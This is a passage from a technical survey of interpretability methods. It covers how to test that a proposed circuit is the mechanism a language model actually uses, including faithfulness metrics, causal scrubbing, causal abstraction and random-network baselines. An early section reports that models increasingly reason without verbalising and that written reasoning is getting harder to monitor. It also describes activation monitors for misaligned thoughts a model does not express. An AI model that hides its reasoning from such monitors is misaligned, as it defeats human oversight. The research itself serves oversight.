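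A reasoning model also does much of its work over many tokens of written text, whereas most of the circuits above finish in one run of the network, so it is unclear how much of the reasoning such circuits could explain. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, a 2026 position paper, sets out three possibilities: the written steps carry the reasoning, the internal states carry it and the text reveals only part, or writing mainly gives the model more computation. The paper argues that researchers should treat internal states as the default object of study. The three possibilities lead to different predictions. For example, if the written steps carry the reasoning, changing a written intermediate result should change the answer even when the researcher restores the original internal states that came before that result.

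Some models are designed to pass vectors from one reasoning step to the next instead of writing the steps as text. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) studied such models with up to 8 billion parameters. A linear map could reconstruct the written version of the reasoning steps from the vectors, and adjusting the vectors along directions found by probes improved performance. Decodability and causal effect therefore agreed to some extent. But a general improvement is weaker evidence than a swap like Texas for California, because the adjustment might help without changing any particular intermediate result.

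Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If these trends continue, more of the steps that matter for safety will be visible only in activations.

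Anthropic's interpretability team has become less focused on finding complete circuits. For years its main aim was to break models into understandable components and explain how these interact. Lindsey writes that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. This work includes monitoring activations for misaligned thoughts that a model doesn't express and investigating why a model misbehaved. Like the sleeper-agent detector, such a monitor may work without an explanation of the circuit.

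Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with measurable results. Neel Nanda, who led the modular addition study, and Joshua Engels, who led the circular-feature study, helped write it.

Cammarata is more optimistic about full mechanisms and argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. A good test would be to trace a computation such as two-hop recall through the original neurons of a model that large, rather than through a replacement model, and then predict what happens when the middle step changes.

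## Checking that a proposed circuit is the one the model uses

A search method returns some circuit for almost any threshold, so its result is only a hypothesis. The table lists the main tests, starting with those that need the fewest assumptions about what the circuit computes.

| Test | What the researcher does | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Ablates everything outside the circuit | The circuit is enough to produce the behaviour on these inputs |
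| Completeness | Removes the same parts from the circuit and from the full model | The circuit does not leave out an important backup |
| Minimality | Removes each part of the circuit, alone and together with others | Every part contributes |
| Causal scrubbing | Swaps activations between inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent | The details that the explanation ignores do not affect the output |
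| Interchange interventions | Swaps the value of one intermediate variable | This part of the network carries the variable, and later parts use it |
| Random circuits and networks | Repeats the analysis where there should be nothing to find | The score is better than chance |
| New inputs, seeds and thresholds | Repeats the analysis under other conditions | The result does not depend on one dataset or setting |

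### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues used the first three tests in 2022 on their circuit for the name task in GPT-2 small. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, measure faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the average logit difference, N is the full network, C is the network with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. A circuit that recovers none of the logit difference scores 0, and one that matches the full network scores 1. The score can exceed 1 if the omitted components lower the logit difference.

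Averaging over prompts can hide a circuit's failures on individual prompts. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3 on every prompt, while the circuit has 6 on half of them and 0 on the rest. The circuit's average is also 3, so if m(∅) is 0, it gets a perfect score even though it gives both answers equal logits on half the prompts.

A faithful circuit can also omit part of the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on statistical standards for the field, illustrates this with a network that copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two units A and B. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. Ablating B by setting it to 0 doesn't change the output on any input, so the circuit {A} is faithful. The circuit {B} is faithful for the same reason.

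A completeness test shows that the circuit {A} omits B. The test requires that, for every set K of components in the circuit, the circuit without K behaves like the full model without K. The circuit {A} fails because, when A is removed from both, the circuit always outputs 0 but the full network still outputs X through B. The circuit {A, B} passes. Researchers test a sample of sets because testing all of them is rarely feasible. For example, the 26 heads of the name circuit have about 67 million subsets.

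Wang and colleagues count a component as necessary if removing it changes the output once some other set of components has been removed. A and B therefore both belong in the circuit, because removing A has an effect once B is gone, and vice versa. A search for the smallest faithful circuit keeps only one of them and discards its backup. {A} and {B} are symmetric, so neither is simpler than the other. But setting A to 1 while X is 0 rules out {B}, because the network then outputs 1 and a circuit without A would output 0.

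### How the choice of ablation changes the score

The value that replaces an ablated component affects both m(C) and m(∅). In an invented example, a circuit contributes 2 to the logit difference and a component outside it contributes 1, so the full model scores 3. Averaged over the dataset, the circuit contributes 0 and the outside component contributes 0.5. On the counterfactual prompt, which has the opposite answer, the circuit contributes −2 and the outside component still contributes 1.

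| Ablation | m(C) | m(∅) | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| Mean | 2.5 | 0.5 | 80% |
| Counterfactual | 3 | −1 | 100% |

All three scores are correct, but they measure different things. A counterfactual ablation only requires the circuit to account for what differs between the two prompts, while a zero ablation also requires it to supply everything they have in common.

The ablation used during the search also matters. Mueller and colleagues score a search method by the area between its faithfulness curve and 1 as the circuit grows from 0.1% to 100% of the network's connections, so lower is better. For the name task in GPT-2 small, attribution patching scored 0.03 with counterfactual ablations and 0.28 with mean ablations. But the evaluation used counterfactual ablations, which favours searches that also used them. Researchers should therefore report the score under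 at least two kinds of ablation.

### Causal scrubbing

Measuring faithfulness tests where a computation happens, but not what each component computes. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests an explanation of what each component does. The researcher states which variable each component carries, then replaces the component's activation with one from a different input that has the same value of that variable. Components that are irrelevant under the explanation get activations from random inputs. The researcher works backwards from the output and chooses new inputs at each step, so one run can combine activations from many inputs. If the explanation is right, the model should perform about as well as before.

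Suppose we think one component of a network carries the sum when the network computes (3 + 4) × 2. We can test this by replacing the component's activation with the one from (1 + 6) × 10, which has the same sum. If we are right, the answer should still be 14. If the component carries only the first number, the answer becomes (1 + 4) × 2 = 10, and if it carries the finished answer, the answer becomes 70.

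Causal scrubbing can show that an explanation ignores something important, but it does not penalise unnecessary detail. If we claim that the component carries both numbers separately, we may swap activations only between inputs that have the same two numbers. The answer will then stay at 14, and the explanation will pass, even if the component carries just the sum.

### Interchange accuracy for each intermediate variable

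In the complementary test, an interchange intervention, the researcher changes a variable and predicts the new answer. A claim about several steps needs a separate score for each intermediate variable. Mueller and colleagues tested whether language models carry the one when they add two-digit numbers. In 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so the carry is 1. In 30 + 47, the carry is 0. If we copy the activations that hold the carry from the model's run on the second sum into its run on the first, the answer should change from 42 to 32.

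The choice of pairs affects what a score means. Half of the pairs used random numbers. In about half of those, both members had the same carry, so the correct result was no change. In the other half of the full set, the carry always differed. An intervention that did nothing would therefore have scored about 25%.

They also studied simple multiple-choice questions. Their proposed algorithm first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. To separate these two variables, they used pairs of questions in which both the position and the letters differed. A patch that copies the position should make the model give the letter at that position in the original question, while a patch that copies the answer letter should make it give the other question's answer letter. The table shows interchange accuracy in the best layer.

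| Variable and model | DAS (%) | Selected neurons (%) | Selected autoencoder features (%) | Whole activation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of the answer, Gemma-2 | 100 | 100 | 89 | 100 |
| Position of the answer, Gemma-2 | 96 | 76 | 57 | 69 |
| Carry, Llama-3.1 | 66 | 64 | 60 | 46 |
| Carry, Gemma-2 | 37 | 45 | 46 | 36 |

The perfect scores in the first row are weak evidence for a multi-step circuit, because copying a whole activation late in the network also copies the finished answer. The position result is more informative because position is an intermediate variable that DAS could change separately from the answer. The carry results are much weaker, and Mueller and colleagues describe those for Gemma-2 as no better than chance.

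Even a perfect score doesn't show whether a component holds the sum of two numbers or the numbers themselves. If it holds 3 and 4 separately and a later component adds them, copying in 1 and 5 changes the answer to 12, just as it would if the component held the sum. A probe can help distinguish these cases, because if the component holds only the sum, a probe should not recover the first number any better than it could from the sum alone. This is one reason to measure decodability even when the causal evidence is strong.

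The links between steps need testing too. If a researcher replaces 21 with 10 while a model computes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, they should check both that the part holding 42 changes to 20 and that the final answer changes to 27. If they check only the final answer, the two intermediate results might still lie on separate routes to it.

### Random circuits and random networks

In 2024, Shi and colleagues developed statistical tests for circuits. Some of these compare a proposed circuit with randomly drawn circuits of the same size. The proposed circuit should preserve the model's behaviour better than most of the random ones, and removing it should damage that behaviour more. Of the six published circuits Shi and colleagues tested, those built into a model by hand fit the criteria closely, while those found in trained transformers fit them to varying degrees.

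Outperforming random circuits is weak evidence that a proposed circuit is the one the model uses. A random set of connections seldom contains a complete path from the input to the output, so even a flawed circuit can beat it. On Mueller and colleagues' measure, where lower is better, random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75 on every task, while the best search method scored at most 0.18.

A second comparison repeats the whole analysis on a randomised network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reviews false findings on networks with random weights from probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal abstraction. Its title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner. A standard analysis falsely found active brain regions because the researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of regions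 tested.

Its proposed test runs the method on B randomised networks and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks scoring at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are just enough for the usual 5% threshold. The networks need no training, and controls that need even less compute include reinitialising one block or applying a random rotation to the residual stream. In the paper's example, probes for sentiment did better than chance at every layer of BERT but were statistically indistinguishable from probes on 100 randomised copies.

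Comparing the proposed circuit with random circuits tests whether this part of the network is special, while running the same method on untrained networks with random weights tests whether it would find an equally good circuit there too.

### New inputs, seeds and thresholds

A circuit or an alignment can depend on details that the proposed algorithm treats as irrelevant, so holding out random examples is not enough. If the algorithm is supposed to work for any name, the test set should contain new names. Mueller and colleagues keep a private test set for the name task, with names and objects that do not appear in the public data.

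Researchers should also repeat the search with different random seeds and, where possible, repeat the analysis on separately trained models. If two searches of the same model find different circuits, the evidence for either circuit is weak. Different circuits found in separately trained models may both be real, since some networks that add modulo p do learn different circuits.

A curve of faithfulness against circuit size is more informative than a single score at one threshold. If the claim concerns one circuit, the researcher should choose its size using data that is not in the final test, as when choosing the site of a probe.

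### What causal abstraction means

Interchange accuracy is an approximate test of a stricter relation called causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if there is a translation from network states to the algorithm's states that respects interventions. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same state as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm:

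τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention ω(i)

The function τ translates states, and ω translates interventions. In the earlier example, copying in the part that holds 1 + 5 makes the network output 12. Setting the sum to 6 in the algorithm also gives 12, so the two agree.

The translation depends on an alignment map φ, an invertible function that rewrites an activation so that each variable has its own coordinates. To swap a variable, the researcher applies φ to two activations, copies the variable's coordinates from one to the other, and applies the inverse of φ to the result. If φ leaves the activation unchanged, each variable must have its own neurons. DAS learns a φ that is a rotation, but the definition also allows φ to be nonlinear.

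### The theorem of Sutter and colleagues

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on φ the relation is almost empty. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as they are for text;
- no two inputs produce the same activation at any layer;
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
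- the network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in order;
- the network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of every such network, as long as the interventions use values that real inputs can produce.

The second and third assumptions show roughly why. Each activation identifies its input exactly, so a flexible enough map can compute any variable of the algorithm and store it in separate coordinates. After a swap, the reverse map can produce an activation that makes the network output whatever answer the algorithm predicts, and the researcher then attributes the map's computation to the network.

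For example, the second XOR network from the first section never computes AND. But if its state still contains a and b, a flexible map can calculate AND from them, swap that value and choose a state that produces the output the proposed circuit predicts. The wrong circuit would then get a perfect score on an interchange test.

### Perfect scores on untrained language models

The theorem shows that suitable nonlinear maps exist, but it doesn't guarantee that training can find them, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train them using reversible neural networks, which can be run in both directions. On the name task, their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which records whether the second sentence repeats the first or the second name. They looked for this variable in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters.

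With nonlinear maps, interchange accuracy reached 100% in randomly initialised models of every size. These models cannot do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes a model that can. In the largest model, an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every checkpoint, although the model only began to learn the task around training step 3,000. A linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

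If untrained networks score 100%, the statistical test above gives p = 1 for any trained network, and the researcher would correctly dismiss the finding. Without the comparison to untrained networks, the researcher could not tell from a high interchange accuracy that the finding should be dismissed.

The maps had low interchange accuracy on test sentences that used different names from the training sentences. In a separate task about whether pairs of objects match, accuracy for one of three proposed algorithms stayed near 50% even with a nonlinear map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that this map was too small.

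### Why the dilemma matters for mismatches

A researcher may want a nonlinear map when a state is causal but not decodable. For example, linear methods largely failed to find the carry variable. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not use a carry, or that they may store it in a nonlinear form, such as the onion code in Csordás and colleagues' recurrent networks. Testing the second explanation requires a nonlinear map, but a flexible enough map might find a carry in a model that has none.

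Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who allows only linear maps can miss nonlinear variables, but if any map is allowed, the test can no longer fail. They see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity, a problem that the debate over probes also left unsolved.

Specifying the form of the code in advance limits how much of the computation a learned map can supply itself. Csordás and colleagues did this with their onion intervention, which left only the token vectors and scales to learn, so the map could supply much less. Fitting the same form to an untrained network would show how much it can still supply.

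### Replies to the dilemma

Sutter and colleagues suggest testing whether an alignment generalises. Their theorem allows a map to memorise how the network treats each input, and the trained maps' failure on new names suggests that they did something similar. However, they did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, so the held-out inputs need to differ in something that the proposed algorithm ignores.

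In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep the permissive definition. In their view, a network implements an algorithm whenever a suitable translation exists, because the translation lets someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But such a claim may explain very little even if it is true. A good explanation also predicts what the system will do on new inputs or after further training.

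Their example is a child who can tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether those two answers are the same. If the child has learned a general algorithm, we would expect the same success when arrows replace the faces. An explanation tied to the original pictures gives no reason to expect this. They also cite work by Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to locate variables and could then better predict whether a model would handle altered versions of a task.

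This reply restores a reason to prefer one alignment over another, but it leaves open which maps to try. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions to vary with the kind of system and task. Using only linear maps has done little harm so far in language models, since they know of no pretrained large language model in which anyone has shown that a causal variable has a nonlinear code. That may be partly because researchers have seldom tried other maps.

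Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) study a related problem in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* Suppose each concept occupies a block of several coordinates, and two researchers describe the same blocks in different coordinates. They proved which changes of coordinates are guaranteed to preserve every causal abstraction built on those blocks. Any invertible change within a block preserves them all, even if it is nonlinear, and so does moving coordinates to new positions. Any change that mixes blocks breaks at least one abstraction.

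XOR again shows why. Let two blocks each hold one bit, x₁ and x₂, and recode them as

y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂, y₂ = x₂

In the old code, we can set x₁ to 0 without looking at x₂. In the new code, the same intervention means copying y₂ into y₁, because the first concept no longer has its own block.

This result makes it safe to allow some nonlinear maps. A researcher can fix the blocks first, for example as the outputs of particular attention heads, and then ignore how each block arranges its contents. But Zaghw and colleagues assume that the blocks and the abstraction are already correct. If one block contains the whole input, a flexible map inside it could still calculate a variable that the network never uses. Their experiment was also small, transferring edits from one autoencoder to four others trained on the same artificial data. The edited outputs were nearly as accurate as ordinary reconstructions.

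### Many explanations for one small network

More than one explanation can fit a network even when the alignment map is restricted. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, making it small enough to check almost every possible explanation.

They listed every subnetwork and ran each one on its own. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each unit in these circuits as a logic gate consistent with its activations, and found an average of about 536 labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

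Next they started from two algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate variables. One algorithm combines OR with the negation of AND, and the other combines "a without b" with "b without a". These are essentially the circuits of the two XOR networks in the first section, but here both fitted the same trained network. They found 159 alignments with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

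As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

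These counts overstate the difficulty for a careful researcher in one respect. A subnetwork counted as a circuit if it gave the right answers on its own, so many of the 85 may omit a backup, and the completeness test might rule those out. That test would not help with the 159 alignments, which had already passed a strict causal test.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets people predict and control the model. Similarly, physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that involve different entities but give the same predictions. For a monitor or a targeted edit, any explanation that works on the relevant inputs may be enough.

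The reply is less satisfying for a claim about hidden steps. If someone claims that a model computes AND on the way to XOR, an equally good explanation without AND undermines that claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, then looking for an intervention that distinguishes them. Adding interventions can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly, but in a large network with many backup components, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

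### Checks against known answers

Researchers can test a method on models whose circuit they already know. They can build such a model by compiling a program into a transformer's weights, or by training a model under constraints that force it to use a chosen circuit. Gupta and colleagues used the second approach in 2024 to make a collection of models called InterpBench.

Mueller and colleagues trained a model of the second kind on the name task and used AUROC to measure how well each search method ranked the planted connections above the others. The table compares these scores with the faithfulness results for GPT-2 small on the same task.

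| Search method | Planted circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small: distance from perfect faithfulness (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching every connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, counterfactual ablation | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

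The method with the best faithfulness did worse than chance at finding the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it because it is slow, which may partly explain the result. They also note that it tests each connection separately, so it can misjudge the effect of removing several at once. One planted model is too few to rank the methods reliably, but the table gives good reason not to treat faithfulness as proof that a circuit is the right one.

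Integrated gradients over inputs gave the best average faithfulness across the benchmark's tasks and models. Circuits made of connections did better than circuits made of whole components. For locating variables, DAS was usually best, and sparse autoencoder features were no better than ordinary neurons. DAS had an advantage because it learns its directions using the proposed algorithm, while the autoencoders learned their features without it.

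Researchers can also use models with known algorithms to test a method for judging whether two models work the same way. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, hand-coded six transformers that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers, and two use counting. They made 100 variants of each and compared the variants' activations. A score near 1 suggests that two models share an algorithm. Variants of the same algorithm scored high. Pairs that used different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting model and a counting model averaged 0.01.

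Sun and Toneva's method could help compare models trained from different seeds without identifying the algorithm each one uses. On the name task, the average score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, and 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, which matches earlier findings that the families use different circuits. But Sun and Toneva created the variants of these language models by altering components outside the published circuits. If those circuits are wrong, the comparison may be wrong too.

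Planted circuits are probably easier to find than natural ones, because their designers know where each variable is and have no reason to add backups. A method that fails on planted circuits is therefore unlikely to be reliable elsewhere, and even if it finds them, it may still fail on an ordinary model.

### A minimum standard of evidence

A researcher who claims to have found a multi-step circuit should at least:

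1. name the components, the connections, every intermediate variable and the range of inputs before running the final tests;
2. report faithfulness at several circuit sizes and with at least two kinds of ablation, and show how it varies between inputs;
3. remove suspected backups from both the circuit and the full model, and check that the two still agree;
4. swap each intermediate variable on pairs where the predicted answer differs from both original answers, and check that the next variable changes too;
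5. start with linear alignment maps, and if a nonlinear one is necessary, fix its form in advance and show that it fails on untrained networks;
6. compare the circuit with random circuits of the same size, and repeat the whole search on at least 20 randomised networks;
7. test on new inputs that differ in something the algorithm treats as irrelevant;
8. repeat the search with other seeds and, if the claim is about more than one model, on separately trained models;
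9. test at least one rival algorithm with different intermediate variables, and report every candidate that survives.

Darade and Thorat's base-digit circuit has not yet been tested by swapping an intermediate variable. Lindsey and colleagues' two-hop graphs each cover only one prompt. Researchers must identify the components of the circuit in Huang and Chang's counting model before they can run most of these tests on it.
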